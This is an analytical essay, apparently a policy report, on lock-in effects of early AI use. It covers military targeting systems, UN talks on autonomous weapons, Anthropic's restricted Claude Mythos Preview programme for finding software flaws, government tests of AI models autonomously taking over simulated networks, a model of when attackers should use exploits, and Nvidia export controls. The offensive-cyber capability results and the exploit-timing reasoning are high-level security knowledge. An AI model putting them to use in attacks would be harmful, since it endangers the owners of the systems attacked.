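Training has a slower effect. Officers who planned their first war in Maven will teach the next group, and may pass on its shortcuts along with its useful features. Kreps argues that rapid deployment also shortens training, so operators rehearse fewer situations in which the technology fails. She proposes that commanders give several units the same inputs and compare their decisions, which would reveal such habits before a war.

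Legal opinions can have a similar effect. A military lawyer who has approved a type of attack many times has precedents to follow, and would have to explain the change if they refused the next one. This is plausible, but the opinions from both campaigns are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it is happening. Secrecy also makes a bad opinion harder to correct, because courts and scholars never see it.

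Public tolerance of errors also matters, because a government has less reason to change if its errors have no political consequences. In the United States, members of Congress have tried to force the release of the Minab inquiry, but the Pentagon has withheld it for months.

States can also create international law through customary rules, which form when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Secret practice contributes little, because other governments can't object to something they don't know about. Neither Israel nor the United States has claimed a right to attack people after a token check. Both say that people make or verify the decisions, which supports a rule requiring human judgement even if their forces sometimes fell short of it. The two campaigns are therefore poor legal precedents for weak review, but much better examples for other armies of how many targets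 staff can process with AI.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has 128 parties and restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule. When the 2021 review conference ended without an agreement to negotiate binding rules, the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity (ICRC, 2021).

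Before the November 2026 review conference, a group of government experts agreed on possible elements of an instrument but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding one. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

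The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement because a binding treaty remains possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier.

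Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that delay risks lock-in. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International urges states to negotiate before these systems "become entrenched in military practice". Red Cross official Cordula Droege warned that it would be harder later to "put the genie back in the bottle", according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*.

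A country's alliances and its general attitude to arms treaties may explain its position on binding rules better than its experience with AI. Two of the states that opposed such rules have used AI heavily in targeting, as we would expect if early users defend what they already have. But the talks had also failed in 2021, before either campaign, and Ukraine, which has used some fully autonomous attack drones, supported or was willing to accept a protocol, according to a Guardian report relayed by LB.ua.

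It is unclear whether any government cited Gaza or Iran as a precedent for or against a treaty. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, mentions concern about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but quotes no state citing such a precedent. The governments' own statements to the conference would be a better source.

The talks may also miss the kind of AI used in both campaigns. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The Gospel, Lavender and Maven recommend targets for a person to approve, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover them. It could even encourage armies to keep a human reviewer who has no time to think. To prevent this, a treaty would have to specify what a reviewer must know and be able to do, which would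 be hard for outsiders to verify.

### Whether errors lead to correction

Critics argue that early use makes weak review normal. Sullivan explains why the usual pressures to fix a faulty product are weaker in war. A company whose hiring software discriminates can expect a lawsuit. In war, the army that uses an AI system gains from its speed, while civilians suffer much of the harm from its mistakes, and secrecy hides the evidence an outsider would need to prove an error.

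The American record since early 2025 partly supports him. The Pentagon cut its civilian-harm teams and about half the staff of its independent testing office while it deployed AI faster. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee military AI, but all three had missed their deadlines and still didn't exist by August 2026. These oversight failures began before the Iran campaign. They may have helped cause its errors, but they don't show that the campaign made weak review normal.

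Others expect experience and scrutiny to improve the process, and have some evidence. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration expanded the Pentagon's work on preventing civilian harm, and reviews by the teams doing this work had become routine. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. Central Command held a symposium on civilian harm in October, and both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to obtain the Minab report. Iran says it has begun legal action in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that cites Iranian state television.

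Within about four years, a new defense secretary had removed most of the teams that grew out of the Kabul strike, which shows how easily a correction can be undone. The change to Maven may last longer, because it runs without extra staff and nobody has to defend its budget each year. But a program can flag a contradiction between two records only if it has access to both, and the analyst's 2019 note about Minab was in a database that the targeting system could not reach.

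American strikes on Iran have continued on a small scale since the ceasefire, including an attack on a missile site on Qeshm Island on 17 November, as The Vanguard USA's *U.S. Jets Strike IRGC Missile Site on Iran's Qeshm Island* (2026) reports. With far fewer targets, staff should have more time for each one. If they still skip the civilian-harm review, lack of time will no longer explain it, and there will be a stronger case that the first day of the war created a habit.

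## Claude Mythos Preview and the timing of cyber capabilities

A cyber attack often reveals the software flaw it relied on, and the victim then repairs it, so the same attack may not work again. Someone else may also find and fix the flaw while the attacker waits. Whoever discovers a flaw early must therefore decide whether to use it now or save it for a more important occasion.

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, helps show when moving first gives an advantage. Anthropic gave the model to defenders in April 2026, before the public could use anything comparable. It also publishes a count of the flaws that have been repaired, and government testers have measured how quickly rivals caught up.

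### Who got the model

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), states that AI models can now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic therefore kept Mythos Preview off general sale. On 7 April it gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own products and in open-source software before attackers had similar tools.

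Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It hoped to give defenders a "durable advantage" and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

Access widened in stages. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members. In October, Anthropic opened a broader programme in which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access. Existing Glasswing members move into one of these levels, so they keep their early position.

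### What the programme found and repaired

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It found another, 16 years old, in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. Developers have repaired both.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

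Repairs to open-source projects went much more slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, relayed Anthropic's count that the projects' maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws it had reported to them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and several asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Companies that used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to check their own code had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Having engineers who could change the code seems to have mattered more than having the best model.

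At the latest count, maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). The share patched had doubled from 6 to 12 percent. But since May, Anthropic had reported about 21 flaws a day while maintainers patched about three. At that rate of patching, the existing backlog alone would take nearly four years to clear.

Some of the reports will be false alarms that need no repair, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without the check by an outside security firm that the others received. The count also includes flaws that other Claude models found, so we can't credit all 629 patches to Mythos Preview. But it covers only open-source projects, so it leaves out repairs that partners made to their own private code.

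VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 217 fixes, a figure Poireault (2026) repeated in the trade press in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic reveals which project an entry concerns only after the time allowed for a repair has passed, which may explain why the ledger shows fewer fixes than the dashboard. The figure of 217 is probably too low, because VulnCheck has itself linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, although a flaw can enter the catalogue before anyone fixes it.

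VulnCheck also compares its 217 fixes with 37,966 findings. But the larger number includes every possible flaw the models flagged, before anyone checked them, and Anthropic had reported only about one in seven of these to maintainers. Still, by Anthropic's own figures, seven in eight reported flaws remained unpatched.

### How long the lead lasted

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus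 4.6.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched this score within weeks. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had also completed the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. By then AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete AISI's other simulated attack.

Open-weight models are a bigger worry for defenders, because their makers can't withdraw them or see how people use them. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two of the best, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. At the newer lag, open-weight equivalents of Mythos Preview would have arrived between early August and early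 November 2026, but AISI warned against this prediction because the closed models in its comparison predated the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

A Chinese model got close sooner on one test. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic's announcement, and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

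Ten attempts are too few to say much about the difference between one success and three. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would succeed once or not at all in about 15 percent of such tests. But other results show that Kimi K3 was clearly behind. It completed 17 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved turning a known flaw into a working attack, it never gained the ability to run any program on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The leading models did so in about 20.

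The table compares rivals' progress with the number of patches. The September figure is the one VulnCheck found on Anthropic's dashboard.

| Date in 2026 | Time since the announcement | What rivals had done | Open-source patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | About six weeks | GPT-5.5 had equalled the first Mythos Preview score | 97 |
| July | About 14 weeks | Kimi K3 had finished once in 10 attempts | No figure |
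| Early September | Five months | Within AISI's range for the open-weight lag | 421 |
| 2 November | Almost seven months | Near the end of that range | 629 |

Defenders therefore completed fewer than 100 open-source patches before a rival company matched the first score. If open-weight models took five to seven months to catch up, defenders had completed between 421 and 629 patches by then.

None of these tests measures success against a well-defended organisation. The simulated network has no active defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms, so the lead in real attacks could have been longer or shorter than in the tests.

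### A model of when to attack

The standard model of this timing problem predates modern AI. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, consider someone who holds one way into a target's computers and can use it in any period, for example in any year. Three things determine the best time:

- Stakes (*s*): how much the owner would gain by using the capability now. The owner knows today's stakes but only the odds of future ones.
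- Stealth (*S*): the probability that the capability will still work in the next period if the owner uses it.
- Persistence (*P*): the probability that it will still work in the next period if the owner leaves it unused.

The owner chooses a threshold, *T*, and uses the capability whenever the stakes are at least that high. *G*(*T*) is the average gain on those occasions. A discount factor, *w*, makes next year's gains worth a little less than this year's. If *V* is the total value of the capability, using it brings the immediate gain plus *wSV*, and holding it back brings *wPV*. Weighting the two by how often each happens gives

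*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × [*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)] × *wPV*

and solving for *V* gives

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *G*(*T*) / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × *w*(*P* − *S*)]

Suppose the stakes are 1 or 10 with equal chance, the discount factor is 0.9 and stealth is 0.3. An owner who attacks every time gains an average of 5.5 per attack, so the capability is worth 5.5 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.3), or about 7.5. Persistence doesn't affect this value, because the owner never leaves the capability unused.

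An owner who waits for high stakes gains 10 from each attack but attacks only half the time. With a persistence of 0.9, the value of waiting is 5 / (0.19 + 0.27), or about 10.9, so waiting is better. With a persistence of 0.3, the value is 5 / 0.73, or about 6.8, and attacking at every opportunity is better because the capability is just as likely to be lost unused as used. In this example, the best policy switches from attacking to waiting at a persistence of about 0.45.

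Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. The worm relied on four unknown flaws, and fixing one of them could have weakened it, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months, and the stakes were high. Under the model, these conditions favor early use, and Stuxnet apparently was used early.

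They also include an economic weapon. In 2010, during a dispute with Japan, China stopped exporting rare earths, minerals used in electronics. Other countries had been happy to rely on cheap Chinese supplies, and China could probably have kept its power over them for years. Once China used it, Japan, the United States and others invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for a more important dispute. They estimated stealth and persistence after the fact, so these cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

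In their model, Axelrod and Iliev also set aside path dependence by assuming that future stakes do not depend on what has already happened. In a real conflict, a first attack could provoke retaliation or make other governments more willing to attack in the same way. Axelrod and Iliev themselves regret that Stuxnet broke a precedent against industrial sabotage by cyber attack.

### How AI could change the timing

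Persistence used to be high, so an attacker who knew of a vulnerability could expect it to last. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that, over three years, other researchers independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the vulnerabilities found in Chrome and Firefox.

A large AI search could change that. Suppose an attacker secretly holds one flaw in Firefox, and Mozilla's 271 fixes were a random sample of all the flaws in the browser. The attacker's flaw had a 73 percent chance of surviving if there were 1,000 flaws in total, and a 32 percent chance if there were 400. In the example above, the attacker should wait in the first case and attack in the second. Nobody knows the true total, and an attacker's flaw may be harder to find than most. But a defensive programme could bring some attacks forward by giving attackers a reason to use their flaws before they are fixed. The model predicts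 the same result from any increase in the effort that people put into finding flaws.

There is still little evidence that others are rediscovering Anthropic's findings. VulnCheck identified 18 flaws that were already patched when Anthropic reported them. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger also rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of the company's own findings. The increase therefore doesn't support VulnCheck's interpretation that other people are finding the flaws first.

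AI may also reduce stealth if defenders use it to notice attacks and write repairs sooner. Russian air defences took months to drive the TB2 from most of the front in Ukraine, whereas a software patch can take two weeks. Lower stealth gives attackers a reason to wait, because they are more likely to lose a capability by using it, whereas faster discovery gives them a reason to act sooner.

Attackers also have AI, so they may be able to find a new flaw soon after losing the use of another. The original model covers a single capability, but we can roughly represent easy replacement by raising stealth to equal persistence. The table uses the same stakes and discount factor as before.

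| Situation | Persistence | Stealth | Value if used every time | Value if saved for high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws last if unused | 0.9 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Defenders find flaws quickly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| Defenders also respond to attacks quickly | 0.3 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Flaws last, and attackers can easily replace them | 0.9 | 0.9 | 28.9 | 26.3 |

In the third row, the two policies are almost equal, but the capability is worth much less to the attacker than in the first row. Defenders may care more about this loss of value than about timing. The last row is the worst for defenders, because each capability is valuable and attackers have no reason to hold back. Slow patching makes this outcome more likely, since unpatched flaws stay exploitable. Seven in eight reported flaws are unpatched, so persistence in open-source software may have fallen much less than one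 would expect from the number of discoveries.

### Repairs last longer than the lead

A lead in capability also shrinks because imitation gets cheaper. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a second RAND study, sets out a framework for this. Once somebody has demonstrated a capability, better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge tend to lower the cost of reproducing it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth pursuing, even if policy stays the same. Export controls and limits on cloud computing raise the cost, which delays actors for whom the capability was barely worth it.

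The delay can be short, as a hypothetical example shows. If reproducing a model costs $100 million at first and the cost halves every six months, a group willing to pay $10 million can afford it after about 20 months. A control that doubles the cost delays the group by another six months. If the cost halved every three months, the same control would delay the group by only three months.

The cost of using a model of a given skill level has also fallen quickly. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on cyber tasks that both models always solved. The two models had similar overall scores on the cyber tasks, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 only five months earlier.

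Sytsma recommends using the time gained from controls to build defences and to control the other things an attacker needs to cause harm with a model. Patches fit this advice well because they keep working after rivals have equally good models. In this limited sense, Project Glasswing has path-dependent effects. If an attacker gets a model like Mythos Preview in 2027, the 271 Firefox flaws will already be fixed in every updated browser, even though Anthropic's original lead will have disappeared.

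But the patches help only people who install them, and Anthropic's count doesn't include how many have. New versions of software also bring new flaws, as Axelrod and Iliev noted about browsers long before AI wrote much code. Defenders will have to keep searching for flaws, and the habits they form may outlast any one set of patches. By May, Palo Alto Networks had put over five times as many patches as usual into its latest release. If it and other companies keep up that pace, the programme will have changed their procedures as well as their code.

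It is harder to say how many of these patches would have happened anyway. GPT-5.5 could attempt similar work within weeks, and ordinary models were already finding many flaws. The head start probably brought most repairs forward by weeks or months, which could still be valuable for any flaw an attacker would otherwise have found in the meantime.

### Objections to the restricted release

Some critics suspect that the restriction was partly marketing. Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world's software, and Anthropic's mythology* recalls that OpenAI called its text generator GPT-2 too dangerous to release in February 2019, then published it in stages by November. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was OpenAI's vice president of research at the time. The comparison is a fair warning about companies' claims, but AISI's tests are independent evidence that Mythos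 Preview was better at attacking networks than earlier models. The same tests support a different criticism, that Anthropic's model wasn't unique for long.

VulnCheck argues that the results don't justify the alarm. The 442 catalogued flaws that it links to Anthropic are about 0.5 percent of all those published in 2026, and it knows of attackers using only two. A low rate of attacks could mean that the flaws were unimportant, or that defenders fixed the important ones in time, which was the purpose of the programme. Telling which is right would require comparing these flaws with similar ones that stayed unpatched for longer.

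The burden on maintainers is a more serious objection. By November, the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Anthropic's published accuracy rate of 94 percent covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts real bugs as accurate findings even if the maintainer does not intend to fix them, so a project can receive many useless reports while the rate stays high.

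At launch, Anthropic set aside up to 25 times as much for free use of Claude Mythos Preview as for donations to open-source security organisations. In May it recognised that verifying and fixing vulnerabilities had become the bottleneck. Some of the free use went into writing patches as well as finding vulnerabilities, but a larger share for maintainers would probably have produced more repairs before rivals caught up.

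Restricting access also meant that most organisations could not search their own systems with the best tool. Anthropic argued that no company, including itself, yet had strong enough safeguards for a general release. A wider release would have helped more defenders, but also given attackers the model while maintainers were still working through the first reports. The restriction made the most sense in the first weeks. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, according to UK AISI and CAISI, so keeping Mythos Preview from other defenders did less to keep such capabilities from attackers.

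## Nvidia's chips and the contest for foreign buyers

Governments also hope to gain a lasting advantage by selling AI abroad before their rivals do. In the American version, a country that fills its first AI data centres with American chips, and runs American models on them, will keep buying from the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) quotes William Kimmitt, the department official in charge of promoting exports, as saying that American leadership in AI "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies". But *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the belief that the United States can "lock in" its lead as a myth that leads to bad policy.

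Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, supplied the great majority of those used by Chinese cloud companies until about the end of 2024. By May 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put its share of the Chinese market at zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Nvidia lost these customers mainly because two governments intervened, so its losses are weak evidence of what buyers would have done without that intervention.

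### How CUDA ties programs to Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's strongest hold on its customers is CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on its chips. Nvidia released it in 2007, long before the current demand for AI. An AI chip does thousands of small calculations at once, so a programmer has to divide a task into pieces that run side by side and plan how data moves in and out of the chip's memory. CUDA provides a language and a set of programs for this, and Nvidia supports it only on its own chips.

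Much of CUDA's value comes from its libraries, collections of ready-made code for common tasks. One multiplies large tables of numbers, which is most of what a language model does. Another moves data between chips when thousands of them work on the same model. Nvidia's engineers have spent years making these libraries faster, and a competitor has to match the libraries before its chips can perform as well in practice as their specifications suggest. Nvidia also supplies tools that find errors and show which part of a program is slowing it down.

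Developers have also added a great deal to the software available for Nvidia's chips. Researchers usually write and test new methods on these chips first, so the published code often works there months before anyone adapts it to other hardware. The fastest code also takes account of details such as how much memory sits next to each processing unit, and may run badly on a chip with a different layout even after a correct translation. Engineers who can write such code are scarce, and most of them learned on CUDA. As with QWERTY typists, their training gives employers a reason to buy Nvidia's chips, which in turn gives new engineers a reason to learn CUDA.

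Most AI developers never write CUDA code, though. They describe their model in PyTorch, a free programming framework that calls Nvidia's libraries. PyTorch also works with chips from AMD, Google and Huawei, so an ordinary model can often run on a different chip after small changes. A company that runs a standard model can therefore switch chips fairly easily, while a laboratory that invents new methods, or tunes its code to get the last 20 percent of speed from its chips, has far more to rewrite.

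### What a switch takes

An engineering team that moves a large model to new chips first writes any operations that the new supplier's libraries lack. It then checks that the model gives the same answers, because chips round numbers slightly differently and small differences can build up during training. Next, the team tunes for speed, which usually takes the longest. It also has to rebuild the software that spreads the work over thousands of chips and recovers when one fails.

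The cost of switching from Nvidia's chips depends more on how complicated the customer's code is than on how many chips run it, so the largest customers have the most reason to leave. Suppose a switch occupies 50 engineers for a year at $400,000 each, or $20 million in total, and the new chips cut computing costs by a fifth. A company that spends $10 million a year on computing would need ten years to recover the money, while one that spends $1 billion would need about five weeks.

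Large AI companies already use alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designs. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, and in 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million of Google's. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic and had good reason to help with the engineering, so a customer without such partners would probably find it harder to adopt other chips.

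Tom's Hardware reports that China's DeepSeek tuned its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips and for CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA. Huawei's engineers reportedly worked with DeepSeek before the launch. DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to the model.

But DeepSeek's change mainly concerned inference, or running a finished model. Training is harder to move to different chips, because researchers keep changing their code and a fault can ruin weeks of work on thousands of chips. A study reported by The Indian Express (*Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*) found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest they were trained on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The United States bans the export of these chips to China. If the study is right, Chinese developers have learned to run their models on Chinese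 hardware but still prefer Nvidia's for training.

### American controls and Chinese permission

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits. When Washington tightened the limits a year later, Nvidia designed the H20. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, then allowed them again within months. That December it also allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip one generation behind Blackwell. Since 2025, however, Beijing has also decided how many of the chips may enter China, so an American licence alone has not been enough.

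| Period | What Washington allowed | What Beijing did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | Weakened chips such as the H20 | Mostly left purchases to companies | Nvidia's revenue from China reached $17.1 billion in 2024 |
| August to October 2025 | The H20, with 15% of revenue going to the US government | Discouraged purchases | About $50 million of H20 sales in a quarter |
| January to July 2026 | The H200, case by case | Blocked most imports | "Minimal" exports |
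| August to October 2026 | The H200, case by case | Let in limited quantities | $2.4 billion of sales in a quarter, including other chips of the same generation |
| From mid-November 2026 | The H200, case by case | Still withheld approval for large imports | Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping |

Nvidia's revenue from China more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion, according to figures in Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025). China's share of Nvidia's revenue halved over the same period, from 26 to 13 percent, because the company was growing even faster elsewhere. The article describes revenue from China as having collapsed steadily since 2021, but sales there fell sharply only in 2025.

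American officials allowed H200 exports to China partly because they hoped to slow China's move to its own chips while keeping the American lead in performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the Commerce Department's conditions: shipments to China may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the government collects a 25 percent tariff as the chips pass through the country.

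Six months later, on 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that "there have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Kessler's description covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

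ByteDance and Tencent then received the first deliveries, but most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By November about 600,000 chips were in storage there, according to two unnamed people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, from the Singapore broadcaster CNA.

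The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the company had sold them all in the quarter that brought in $2.4 billion, it would have received only $4,000 for each, while Chinese companies have ordered a less powerful Nvidia graphics card at nearly $12,000. If an H200 sells for $25,000, which is a guess, $2.4 billion would pay for about 96,000. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the estimate is too high.

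On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. It gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before in a personal scandal that drew attention to Nvidia's business in China, and Nvidia already had little to gain from shipping more because of Beijing's import limits. Huang has since returned to the post, and on 1 December he defended sales to China in remarks to Congress.

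The Commerce Department also closed a large gap in its controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting time on them in Southeast Asia, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, converted from the government's unit of performance given in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

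Chinese buyers don't know how long this will last. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures against the new rule, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. But after meeting China's president that same week, Trump suggested that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

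### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Huang argues that a ban on all sales would push China to build up its own industry faster, while American sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia earns money from these sales, so he is not neutral, but he describes the same mechanism as Arthur's model. Each Chinese company that buys from Huawei gives it income, fault reports and more trained engineers, which makes Huawei's chips more attractive to the next company.

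Others want to block sales. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that selling chips would boost Chinese industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Chinese laboratories say that a shortage of computing power is one of their main constraints, so each chip lets them train or run more models. On this view, China will replace Nvidia as soon as it can, and any chips it buys in the meantime add to its computing power. Amodei's company competes with Chinese laboratories, so he isn't neutral either.

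The disagreement depends on whether an imported chip replaces a Huawei chip or adds to China's supply. Huawei aims to make about 750,000 of its main AI chip, the Ascend 950PR, in 2026. If Chinese companies want two million chips and Beijing lets in 200,000 H200s, Huawei still sells everything it makes, and China gets about a quarter more chips. If Huawei could make all two million, the same imports would take sales away from it.

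Huawei cannot currently make enough AI chips to meet demand. It expects revenue of about $12 billion from them in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and Tom's Hardware reported in May that demand would exceed its planned output. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted in September that supply could not keep up. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes Huawei's 950PR chip without the most advanced production machines, which China cannot buy, and gets fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than its Taiwanese competitor TSMC. This is why Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has called controls on chipmaking equipment crucial. While these controls limit Huawei's output, a ban on American chips gives Huawei few customers that it could supply.

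Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting large numbers of them to work as one machine, which takes more chips and more electricity. Huawei says it has installed over 1,000 such systems built from an older chip, and that its next chip is three quarters ahead of schedule, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Huawei's Eric Xu also says that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, but he concedes that the figures are hard to collect, as ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports. His claim is plausible for licensed sales, since Huawei's forecast for the year averages $3 billion a quarter, compared with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in its best recent quarter. Neither figure includes smuggled or rented chips.

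Huang's argument is stronger for software than for sales, because a developer who trains on H200s keeps writing CUDA code even when Huawei has sold out. But Beijing's purchasing rules limit this effect too. In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should use Chinese chips first for inference. Inference repeats the same calculations billions of times, so tuning it for a new chip is soon worth the effort, and a company can move one model at a time. The rules reserve for Huawei the work that is easiest to switch and allow Nvidia where Chinese companies need it most. Officials can withdraw that permission once Huawei's training chips are good enough.

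Chinese companies would buy more from Nvidia if they could. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of its less powerful graphics cards for over $35 billion, nearly three times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for the year. By the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market were asking about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. The price of Huawei's 950PR had risen by about 20 percent by May. The contrast suggests that buyers value Nvidia's chips highly, but it does not show how much of that value comes from CUDA, because the H200 is also a better chip for training and unofficial sellers charge for the risk they take.

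The American controls may have had path-dependent effects. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but the controls gave private companies a reason to accept slower chips and unfamiliar software. When Washington relaxed the controls in 2026, Beijing didn't relax its own limits. A Chinese company that rebuilt its code around the H200 in January would have seen Nvidia stop shipping the chip in November. Renewed access can't restore the situation of 2021, because buyers now know how easily they can lose that access.

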